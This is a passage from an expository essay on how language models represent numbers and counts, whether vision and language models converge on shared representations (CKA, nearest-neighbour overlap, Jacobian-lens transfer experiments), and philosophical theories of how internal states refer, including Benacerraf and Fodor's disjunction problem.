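The list in brackets has nine entries, and the matrix C assigns each of them a direction in the hidden state. The first entry grows steadily with a. Each sine and cosine pair places a on a circle that it goes round once every T numbers. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark keep the name for a line combined with four circles. (The circle with period 2 has only two points on it, one for even numbers and one for odd.)

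Kantamneni and Tegmark used Fourier analysis to measure how strongly waves of each period contribute to the hidden states. This suggested periods of 2, 5 and 10, and they added a period of 100 partly because we write numbers in base 10. The analysis is a little fragile, since the peak at period 2 appeared for the numbers 0 to 360 but not for 0 to 361.

The better evidence comes from interventions. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the hidden state for that number with the one that the helix formula predicts for the right number. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the right answer. For comparison, they inserted the actual hidden state, or a version that kept only the nine directions along which the states vary most (the principal components). The table gives the increase at the best layer:

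| Task | Actual hidden state | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix restored 86% of the effect of the actual hidden state. It also worked for numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark left out when fitting it, whereas a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Deleting the helix's directions did about as much damage as deleting the whole hidden state. But the helix did worse than the principal components on three of the six tasks, so the hidden states probably contain something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

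### Adding by angles

A model that places numbers on a circle can add them by rotation, as on a clock. With period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, or a full turn plus 72 degrees. This is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

The model holds sines and cosines, though, and adding the two vectors would not add their angles. It would need something like these identities:

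cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 7, the cosine and sine are −0.31 and −0.95; for 5, they are −1 and 0. The formulas give 0.31 and 0.95, which are the cosine and sine of 72 degrees.

The period-10 circle can't supply the tens digit, because all numbers ending in 2, such as 2 and 12, share the same position. The circles with periods 2 and 5 don't help, since their periods divide 10 and positions on them depend only on the last digit. On the period-100 circle, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 7 is at 25.2 degrees, 5 is at 18 degrees, and their sum, 43.2 degrees, is the position of 12. An error of 4 degrees would turn 12 into 11 or 13 if the model used only the period-100 circle. But once the other circles have narrowed the answer to numbers ending in 2, the nearest alternatives are 2 and 22, each 36 degrees away. Sums above 99 also need the linear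 term, because numbers that differ by 100, such as 20 and 120, have the same position on all four circles.

The division of labour may explain why a model would use circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors, with an R² of 0.997, and tried to add along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J. GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with this explanation. Over 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, which leaves the last digit correct.

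In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The small networks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the multiplications that the identities require, so they know the inputs and output of the step that builds the sum's helix, but not how it works. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama, and they suspect that Llama uses other methods as well. A model like Gemma, which splits 47 into 4 and 7, also needs a way to combine the digits.

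### What comes from the data and what from the task

In April 2026, Fu, Zhou and colleagues showed in *Convergent Evolution* that periodic patterns are much easier to find than useful ones. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in the number embeddings of every model they examined that had learned from ordinary text, including simple word embeddings. The same peaks appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people favour round numbers.

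A peak means that numbers with different last digits have different average vectors. It doesn't mean that a linear probe can tell the groups apart. Suppose that the embedding of n is a single value, made by adding 1 if n is odd and a further amount B for every two steps up the number line. For the numbers from 0 to 5, the two cases look like this:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
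| B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B = 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |

In both rows, the odd numbers average exactly 1 more than the even ones, so the peak at period 2 is equally high. A cut at 0.5 separates odd from even in the first row, but no single cut separates them in the second.

To find out what makes the groups separable, Fu and colleagues trained transformers of about 300 million parameters on ten billion tokens of web text and altered how numbers appeared in it. They then trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its embedding. The scores are on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

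| Training condition | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| Attention confined to segments with at most eight numbers | 77.2 |
| Attention confined to segments with one number | 45.0 |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number drawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

The peaks remained in every condition, so they come from frequencies alone. Separable digits come from the words and other numbers that appear around a number. The circle of months has the same kind of source.

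The network's design and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's constants) also make a difference. A transformer scored 85.4 with the optimiser Muon and 72.1 with AdamW, but Mamba-2, which has a different design, did slightly better with AdamW. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had a higher peak at period 10 than the transformer but scored no better than chance. Its score rose to 39 with connections that add each layer's input to its output, as transformers have.

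Whether models trained only on addition learned the same structure depended on the tokeniser. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens, each token of the answer had to wrap round at 1,000, so that 700 plus 500 gives 200 and a carry. This wrapping favours circular representations, and models trained with either optimiser had almost perfect scores. When every number and sum fitted into a single token, nothing wrapped round, the scores stayed near chance, and the peaks depended on the optimiser and the random seed.

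The periods also depended on the numeral system. Addition in base 15 produced periods 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10, while base 16 produced no useful periods. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15, unlike 16, are products of smaller numbers with no common factor. That can't be the full explanation, because in any base, including 16, whether a sum is even depends only on whether its two terms are even.

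The circles with period 10 therefore encode a fact about how we write numbers. A number's last digit depends on the notation, unlike properties such as being prime. Larger models may encode more than the notation. In DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, a probe could also read the remainder after division by 7 (a score of 84.4), which can't be determined from the last digit. Most smaller models scored near chance on this.

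### "Seven" and "red"

Paul Benacerraf's 1965 paper *What Numbers Could Not Be* suggests that representing the number seven, and not just the numeral, requires less of a vector than representing what most words stand for. Mathematicians can define the numbers as sets in different ways. Ernst Zermelo defined 0 as the empty set, ∅, and each later number as the set whose only member is the number before it, so 2 is {{∅}}. John von Neumann defined each number as the set of all smaller numbers, so 2 is {∅, {∅}}. The truths of arithmetic are the same under both definitions, but 0 is a member of 2 only under von Neumann's, and nothing about the number two determines which definition is right. Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets or any other objects, and that being the number two is just having a certain position in an infinite sequence with a first member.

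If so, the relabelling problem is less serious for numbers than for months. The circle of months can be rotated, but shifting a sequence that has a first member would leave out its first member, so the relation "comes just after" fixes every position. Newman's objection still allows us to exchange 3 and 10 and give "comes just after" an odd new meaning to match. But the result is another sequence with the same structure, and on Benacerraf's view there is no further fact to get wrong, whereas a similar exchange of months leaves a word referring to the wrong month. "Red" is like the months, because a system whose word "red" referred to green would have the wrong colour even if every other colour word were adjusted to preserve the relations.

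The argument applies only to a system with the right structure, and a helix for numbers from 0 to 99 isn't an endless sequence. In GPT-J, the hidden states change abruptly at 100. But a model can handle longer numbers by adding them group by group, so its abilities may extend beyond any one set of vectors.

Benacerraf also thought counting involved more than reciting numerals in order. There are seven apples on a table if you can pair them one-to-one with the numerals from 1 to 7. Someone who knew that 7 + 5 = 12 but could never apply "seven" to seven things would seem to lack part of the concept. Text contains things to count, such as the letters in a string, though it contains no red things. A text-only model therefore has a chance to apply numerals without images.

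### Counting stones and dots

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the ability to count characters carries over to pictures. They trained a small model to count characters in text up to 99 and black stones on a Go board up to 49. It counted perfectly within both limits. It never counted 50 or more stones correctly, although it could count 50 characters and had a token for the answer. Instead, it often answered "49" or a small number such as 5. It had not learned a general rule for counting characters either, because it failed as soon as the count reached 100.

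Pang and colleagues argue that the model perceives the quantity but can't name it. A linear probe trained on boards with up to 49 stones recovered the count almost perfectly up to 120. However, the probe only detected whether each patch contained a black stone, and the experimenters added up the detections. This shows that the vision encoder registers the stones, but not that the model adds them up, which is most of counting. A comparison task is better evidence. The model had to judge whether a board and a string of characters contained the same number of items, and it was right more than 70% of the time for 50 to 99 stones, where chance is 50%. This suggests that it represented those quantities at least roughly, even though it couldn't name them.

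In 74% of cases, the attention heads the model needed to count stones did not overlap with those it needed to count characters. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model has two separate representations of quantity instead of one concept of number. They found a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-32B, which did well with characters but became unreliable with more than about five stones, even on a six-by-six board. This agrees with probing results cited in *GeoScope* (2026), in which vision encoders represent the number of objects early on, while performance varies with the language model.

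Pang and colleagues think that more data alone won't solve the problem, but results from October 2026 make this less certain. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on pictures of black dots and measured how far each could count with at least 80% of its answers exactly right. The limit was 3 dots for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with wide margins of error for several models. The Gemini models reason in hidden text before they answer, so they may not count at a glance, which people don't do either.

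Jia and colleagues also tested principles that the psychologists Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel had identified in children's counting. Each item gets exactly one number word, the last word gives the total, and the order of counting doesn't matter. The models could place numbered tags on the picture, which left a record of how they counted. When the experimenters secretly removed a tag, Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it in 84% of cases. When it recounted in the opposite order, it gave the same total in 86% of cases, about as often as when it repeated the same order. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reversing the order reduced agreement between the two totals from 65% to 44%. GPT-5 mini often gave a total that differed from the number of tags it had placed.

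On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, the best model counted correctly only 52% of the time. When models that could place tags accurately made errors, they usually missed objects and seldom counted one twice. A person who loses count in a crowd still knows what "seventy" means, so these errors are weak evidence that a model lacks number concepts. Failing to count eight stones on a clear board is stronger evidence if the same model can count eight characters, because being able to count any kind of thing is part of what makes a number word general.

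### Formal proof

A proof language such as Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013, states the structure of numbers explicitly. Its definition of the natural numbers has a starting point, 0, and an operation S that gives the next number. Two rules define addition:

n + 0 = n
n + S(m) = S(n + m)

Since 5 is S(4), the second rule turns 7 + 5 into S(7 + 4). Applying it four more times and then the first rule once gives S(S(S(S(S(7))))), which is 12. This derivation treats numbers only as positions in a sequence, much as Benacerraf described them, and uses no angles or last digits.

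Lean's syntax is unambiguous, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no bugs, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and the stated definitions, whether a mathematician wrote the proof or a language model found it by trial and error. By October 2026, OpenAI had published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

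The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at 0, so 5 − 7 = 0, and dividing any number by 0 gives 0. Someone who reads "n / 0 = 0" as a discovery about ordinary division has misunderstood a correct theorem. A reader also can't infer a model's internal format from a proof it wrote, since the model might have used a helix, a set of heuristics or something else.

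Unlike Bender and Koller's imagined learner of Java, a model trained with a proof checker receives feedback on whether its proofs are valid, which imitation alone does not guarantee. But validity is a relation among formulas. If someone renamed the natural numbers "apples" throughout Lean's library, the kernel would accept all the same proofs. Benacerraf's argument suggests that pure arithmetic requires nothing more, but to apply a theorem to real apples, a system must also be able to count them.

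## Whether vision and language models arrive at the same representations

Photographs and sentences are often about the same things, so a model trained only on photographs and a model trained only on text might learn to represent those things in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that this happens, and that it happens more as models improve. They hypothesize that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside, and the paper treats images and texts as such shadows.

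### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Second, larger models can get closer to the best representation, if there is one. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which rules out many needlessly complicated ones. These are reasons to expect strong models to resemble one another, but they don't establish what the models converge on.

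To answer that, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world made up of separate events. Every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one caption, and no two events share either. A contrastive learner that receives only pictures learns to distinguish pairs from nearby moments from random pairs. At its best, the dot products of its vectors are

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

where PMI is the same pointwise mutual information that describes word embeddings, and c is a constant. Suppose that lightning and rain occur close together four times as often as chance would predict. In this world, so do their pictures, and so do their captions, which gives both pairs the same PMI. A learner trained on captions therefore ends up with the same dot products as one trained on pictures, up to a constant, although neither has received any of the other's data.

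The conclusion depends on the one-to-one assumption. But real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and it is hard to imagine a picture that conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that representations can agree only to the extent that images and text share information.

As part of their evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more visual tasks had more similar representations. They also compared language models with vision models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is a strong match obscured by noise or a weak match, which depends on what the score measures.

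### Two measures of alignment

The vectors of two models usually have different lengths and different axes, so researchers compare the relations among items within each model. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the measure behind the 0.16, uses each item's k nearest neighbours. If V(i) is the set of k items closest to item i in the vision model, and L(i) is the same set in the language model, the score for that item is

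|V(i) ∩ L(i)| / k

and the overlap is the average score over all items.

Suppose we have five photographs with captions, and each model places them along a line (the values are invented):

| | dog | wolf | cat | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Language model | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

The vision model puts the dog beside the wolf, which looks like it, and the language model puts the dog beside the cat, which is also a pet. With k = 1, only the car and the bus have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. With k = 2, each animal's neighbours are the other two animals in both models, while the car and the bus each have one of their two neighbours in common across the models. The overlap is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.8. Unrelated arrangements of n items would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.25 for k = 1 and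 0.5 for k = 2. The overlap therefore tests fine distinctions when k is a small share of the collection and mostly broad categories when k is a larger share.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of items at once. For each model, we subtract the average vector from every item's vector and then compute the dot product of every pair of items. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two resulting tables. If the centred vectors are the rows of X for one model and Y for the other,

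CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, CKA is 0.93. The gap between animals and vehicles dominates the dot products, and it makes little difference that the wolf and the cat have changed places. The same two models therefore score 0.4, 0.8 or 0.93, depending on the measure.

### A larger collection of images

The comparison with Wikipedia captions used 1,024 image-text pairs and ten neighbours. In so small a collection, a photograph's nearest neighbour may have little to do with it, simply because there is nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same 1,024 pairs as queries but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. The table gives the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA:

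| Collection searched | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The larger collection also came from a different source, but the overlap dropped sharply with a million pairs from Wikipedia too. With more pairs to choose from, vision and language models can find different good matches. A vision model might find a car in the same pose as the one in the query, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

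Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still agreed on many of the ten closest items in the larger collections, with overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. The overlap of 0.008 between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA is much lower, but it is far above chance, which would give less than one in a million for ten items out of 15 million. The two models therefore do have something in common. Koepke and colleagues found it by increasing k, the number of neighbours compared, as the collection grew. When k was one hundredth of the collection, the overlap stayed about the same at every size. The original experiment compared ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about one hundredth, so it had measured agreement about broad categories.

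The finding that better language models match vision models more closely also depends on how many nearest neighbours are compared. With a million image-text pairs, the trend disappeared when ten neighbours were compared and returned when the number was 10,000, one hundredth of the collection.

Koepke and colleagues separated broad from fine structure in another way, using ImageNet, whose photographs are sorted into classes. They added a measure called representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. Agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92% of the agreement between two vision models on CKA, but only 51 to 58% on RSA. RSA was highest, at 0.75, when each model kept only its three main directions of variation, and fell to 0.55 as the others were added back. Noise can't explain this, because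 vision models largely agree with one another about the finer differences, and so do language models.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text lead to the same broad categories but to different arrangements within them. The large collections support this well, but the comparison by class supports it less clearly. Within classes, RSA between vision and language models was 77 to 85% of the level for two vision models. Between class averages, it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The shortfall relative to two vision models was therefore similar within and between classes.

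More detailed captions raised the agreement, but only up to a length of 100 to 250 words. This suggests that missing detail is not the whole explanation, although Google's Gemini wrote these captions and may have left out the details that matter.

### Calibrated scores

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that large models can score higher on alignment without being more alike. When the vectors are long compared with the number of items, even unrelated models have a positive CKA score, which rises with vector length. Researchers also tend to report the highest score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so their best score is more likely to be high by chance.

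To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, and record the best score over all layers. They repeat this many times to find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

where s is the original score. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, a score of 0.4 becomes 0.2, and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.

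Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, again using 1,024 captioned images. CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability before calibration and at 0.45 afterwards. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on a common overall geometry. The distances between neighbours also differ across models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly reports that, for 204 model pairs, calibrated alignment fell substantially when the measure also required the cosine similarities to match closely.

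Much of the conflict between Gröger and colleagues' results and those of Koepke and colleagues comes from different uses of the word "local". Gröger and colleagues find that local agreement survives and global agreement doesn't, which may seem the opposite of what Koepke and colleagues found. But these "local" neighbourhoods are ten items out of 1,024, which Koepke and colleagues count as coarse. The results for CKA also answer different questions. Gröger and colleagues ask whether CKA rises as language models improve, while Koepke and colleagues ask how high it is compared with CKA between two models of the same kind. It could be fairly high for all the models without rising much, and the longer captions may also have raised it.

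### Untrained networks and better captions

Models can score high on measures of representational similarity even before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the representations of 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The models' average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also lower after training, at 0.435 compared with 0.592. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design and that training makes their representations less alike.

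The scores vary widely between layers, though. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of about 0 for the embeddings and 0.944 for the middle layers, which is higher than the figure for untrained models. All these networks also received the same text. Two untrained networks of similar design can preserve the same differences between sentences without having learned anything, but an untrained vision model and an untrained language model receive no common input. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust high scores between language models, but weaker evidence against high scores between vision and language models. Comparisons with the brain raise a similar doubt. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, describe a study in which the apparent advantage of larger language models shrank or reversed when they were compared with untrained models of the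 same size.

In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the quality of the captions makes a difference. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3, and correlated the overlap with the language models' scores on the MMLU exam questions:

| Captions | Correlation with exam scores |
|---|---|
| Detailed, written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
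| The same, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Short, written by a model (CC3M) | 0.26 |

The shortened captions did nearly as well as the full ones, so accuracy and relevance seem to matter more than length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with performance on mathematical word problems, which depend less on knowing what things look like. On the detailed captions, the overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3. This was higher than the overlap between CLIP's two encoders, which learned from images paired with captions, but well below the 0.5 or so for two models of the same kind.

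Koepke and colleagues reported that the trend levels off. They fitted a line to the older language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, this line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. Herbst and colleagues correlated older and newer models together, so part of their correlation could come from the difference between weak and strong models, even if alignment has stopped improving among the strongest. They also used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so they measured agreement about broad categories.

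*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". This is fair if convergence means that separately trained vision and language models have similar broad categories, but there is little evidence that the finer structure of their representations is becoming the same.

### The Jacobian lens

Two models could share structure in their representations that neither of them uses. Usama and Chang found a possible example in language models. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly. On other models, the probe was 66% accurate, slightly above the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. But when they removed the information the probe relied on, at most 5.5% of the answers changed on average. To find out whether vision and language models share structure that affects their behavior,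 an experimenter has to alter that structure and check whether the behavior changes.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues had introduced a few months earlier. In a language model, each word has an output vector, and its dot product with the final hidden state gives the word's score. The lens works backwards from this score to find the direction in an earlier hidden state that would raise it the most.

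A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the final hidden state changes when each number in an earlier hidden state changes slightly. Averaging this table over many texts gives a matrix J, and a word with the output vector u has the lens vector

v = Jᵀu

Suppose the hidden state and the final state each have two numbers. Raising the first hidden number raises only the first final number, by the same amount. Raising the second hidden number raises the first final number by half as much and the second by twice as much. If the output vector for "dog" is (1, 1), its lens vector is (1, 2.5). We can check this by adding 0.1 to the second hidden number. The final state changes by (0.05, 0.2), so the score for "dog" rises by 0.25, which is 2.5 times the 0.1 we added.

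Murphy and Brostow then ask whether a rotation can turn one model's lens vectors into another's. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so this can work only if the two models arrange the words in the same way. Suppose "dog" and "cat" are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the other. A quarter turn maps the first pair onto the second. It also maps "elephant", which was not used to choose the rotation, from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). If the models have the same arrangement, adding (−0.8, 0.6) to the second model's hidden states should make it more likely to produce "elephant".

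### Turning a dog into an elephant

In the main experiment, the receiving model was the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. Murphy and Brostow found its lens vectors by tracing how changes to the vectors of image patches affect the words in its answer. They fitted the rotation on 1,446 words, leaving out the words for the test objects. They took the lens vectors for "elephant" and "dog" from Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, subtracted "dog" from "elephant" and rotated the result. When they added the rotated vector to the patch vectors for a photograph of a dog, Qwen3-VL answered that the picture showed an elephant.

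The most informative test used two photographs of the same kind of object, placed side by side. Murphy and Brostow changed only one half and asked what was in each. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL reported the new object in that half alone, over 24 pairs of objects and four source models, three of them text-only:

| Change to one half | New object reported there only |
|---|---|
| Rotated vector from a language model | 92% |
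| Qwen3-VL's own vector | 100% |
| Real photograph of the new object | 90% |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0% |
| No change | 0.05% |

The vector can't simply have made the model say "elephant" whatever the question, because the other half kept its original description. Its effect also depended on the picture, since it produced the new object in only 26 to 38% of cases when the photograph was unrelated or blank. When questions asked about visual attributes without naming the object, the answers fit the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% without the vector.

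Ordinary word statistics appear to account for part of this result. On whole photographs, rotated vectors from GloVe, a simple set of word embeddings, changed the object in 51% of cases, compared with 87% for rotated lens vectors. Using the language model's output vectors directly, without tracing them back through its layers, worked nearly as well as using the lens (78% against 84% in one comparison). Much of the shared structure is therefore already in how the language model arranges words at its output.

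Qwen3-VL is also a mixed case, since it learned from images paired with text and answers through its own language model. Its lens vectors describe how image patches affect that language model's words. The experiment therefore shows that a text-only model's arrangement of words fits the connections Qwen3-VL has learned between patches and words, but it doesn't show that training on images alone would produce the same arrangement.

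### Classifiers trained without text

Murphy and Brostow studied 19 vision transformers that had never processed text. These networks had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which were identified only by number. Murphy and Brostow knew the class names, so they could fit a rotation on almost 600 of the classes and test it on 120 others.

Vectors from language models raised a classifier's score for the intended class by 3.10 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the odds of that class by about 20. The score rose for all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model, and transfer from classifiers to language models also worked. However, a classifier's own vector raised the score by 13.5, so the transferred vector had only 23% of that effect. In the opposite direction, the figure was 20%.

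About two thirds of the rise in the target's probability was shared with closely related classes. For example, if the target was one breed of dog, other breeds would also become more likely. The target's probability rose more than that of any related class in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. This pattern resembles the results on larger image collections, where agreement was good on the general category but much weaker on the specific class.

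The classifiers were trained without text, but they did have labels, because people had sorted the photographs into categories with English names. DINOv2, which learns without labels, showed no such agreement. Even after Murphy and Brostow gave it a simple classifier, the neighbours of its lens vectors matched those in language models less well than the neighbours in a version with random layers did (0.140 against 0.174). They conclude that this kind of agreement seems to require a network trained end to end to produce words or categories. The earlier comparisons found that DINOv2's ordinary vectors do resemble those of language models, so the two differ only in how their vectors affect an output.

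### Matching without known pairs

Murphy and Brostow needed hundreds of words with known counterparts to fit their rotations. But Anders Søgaard's proposal for connecting words with things requires a system to find the counterparts by itself, because anyone who supplies the pairs has already connected the words with the things.

Translating between embeddings without paired examples works well for text models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues trained a translator, vec2vec, between the embeddings of different text encoders without telling it which vectors came from the same text. It maps both sets of vectors into a common space. According to Koepke and colleagues, it relies on cycle consistency, which requires that a vector translated into the other space and back return to where it began. In one case, the translated vectors had an average cosine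 similarity of 0.80 with the correct ones, and the correct text was the closest match 99% of the time, compared with almost never without translation. But both encoders had learned from text, so the translation connects words only with other words.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried the harder task of matching images with words. They looked for the pairing that makes distances among the images agree best with distances among the words. Five items allow only 120 pairings, but 100 items allow about 10¹⁵⁸, too many to try them all, so they needed a more efficient search. They found correct matches for many sets of items and developed a way to pick out sets that are likely to match. They also built an image classifier that used no labelled images and did better than guessing. Koepke and colleagues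 note that the experiments used small collections, such as 100 kinds of object, and argue that such results don't scale to realistic data.

These results weaken the version of the relabelling objection that relies on symmetry, such as the symmetry of the circle of months, because the best pairing is mostly correct for at least some sets of everyday objects.

The best fit can still be wrong. In the example of the five photographs, one pairing matches the dog, the car and the bus correctly but swaps the captions for the wolf and the cat. All the distances agree perfectly under this pairing, so they can't reveal the mistake. If vision and language models agree about categories but disagree within them, we should expect mistakes of this kind. A system could correct them with a few known pairs.

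And even a perfect match would only pass on whatever connection with wolves the vision model's vectors already had.

### A shared world or a shared source

Huh and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that, if their hypothesis is right, language models would achieve "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" without any images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It objects that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues define it, is not a representation, so representations can't converge on it. One could reply that representations may still converge on a way of representing that model, such as the table of PMI values in the idealised world. But that reply again depends on the assumption that pictures and captions correspond one-to-one, which the paper also criticises.

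Vision and language models could arrive at similar representations for two reasons. One is that images and text reflect the same world. Dogs and wolves, for example, are alike in many ways, and this affects both photographs of them and sentences about them. The other is that both kinds of data reflect human categories, because people also write the captions, choose the classes and decide what is worth photographing.

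The best evidence that the world itself contributes to the similarity between vision and language models comes from DINOv2. It was trained on images without captions or labels, yet its broad categories match those of language models to some extent. Human interests still influence the data, because people took the photographs, usually with a recognisable object in view. But no label marked two pictures of dogs as belonging together, so the network must have grouped them by what dogs look like.

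Landau and Keren argue that without an account of what fixes a representation's content, supporters of the hypothesis risk mistaking a spurious correlation for representation. They suggest reading the hypothesis more modestly, as the claim that models converge on the statistical structure behind their observations. They think a stronger version would have to consider what models do with their representations. Murphy and Brostow's experiments begin to do this, since the vectors they moved changed what another model did.

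Even if the representations in vision and language models agreed perfectly and affected behaviour, we would still face the disjunction problem of determining exactly what a state is about. Two mercury thermometers on the same wall rise and fall together, and we can't tell from this whether they represent the temperature of the room, the temperature of the wall or nothing at all.

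## How an internal vector could refer to something in the world

Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem and illustrated it with horses and cows. Suppose an animal has an internal state that becomes active whenever it sees a horse, and also whenever it sees a cow on a dark night. We would like to say that the state means "horse" and that the animal mistakes the cow for one. Now suppose the animal meets 50 horses, 40 cows in daylight and 10 cows on dark nights. The state correctly indicates whether there is a horse in 90 of these 100 encounters, and whether there is a "horse or cow on a dark night" in all 100. If a state means whatever it correlates with best, this one means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the animal made no mistake about the cows.

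A probe can't settle the matter. It would be 90% accurate if trained on this state with the label "horse" and 100% accurate with the disjunctive label, and more encounters of the same kind would only confirm the difference. A theory of reference therefore has to explain how a state can be wrong, so the state's content can't simply be whatever activates it.

Resemblance isn't enough to determine what a representation refers to. A photograph of one identical twin resembles the other twin just as much. The twin also resembles the photograph, but she doesn't represent it. Matching structures have the same problems. A circle of vectors that matches the cycle of months also matches any other cycle of twelve, and the months match the vectors without representing them. The photograph is of the twin who stood in front of the camera, which suggests that reference depends on what caused the representation.

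### Causes and functions

The simplest causal theory holds that a state refers to whatever causes it. If both horses and dimly lit cows cause a state, the theory implies that it refers to both. To rule out the cows, Fodor added the condition that they activate the state only because horses do. If horses stopped activating it, cows would stop too, but if the perceiver's night vision improved and cows no longer activated it, horses still would. On this account, the state means "horse". Critics reply that horses activate the state only because of how they look, so by the same reasoning it might mean "horse-like appearance".

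Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and others developed from the 1980s, explain representation by function instead. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. Similarly, a state represents horses if evolution or learning preserved it because it carried information about horses. When a cow activates it, the state fails to perform its function, like a heart that fails to pump.

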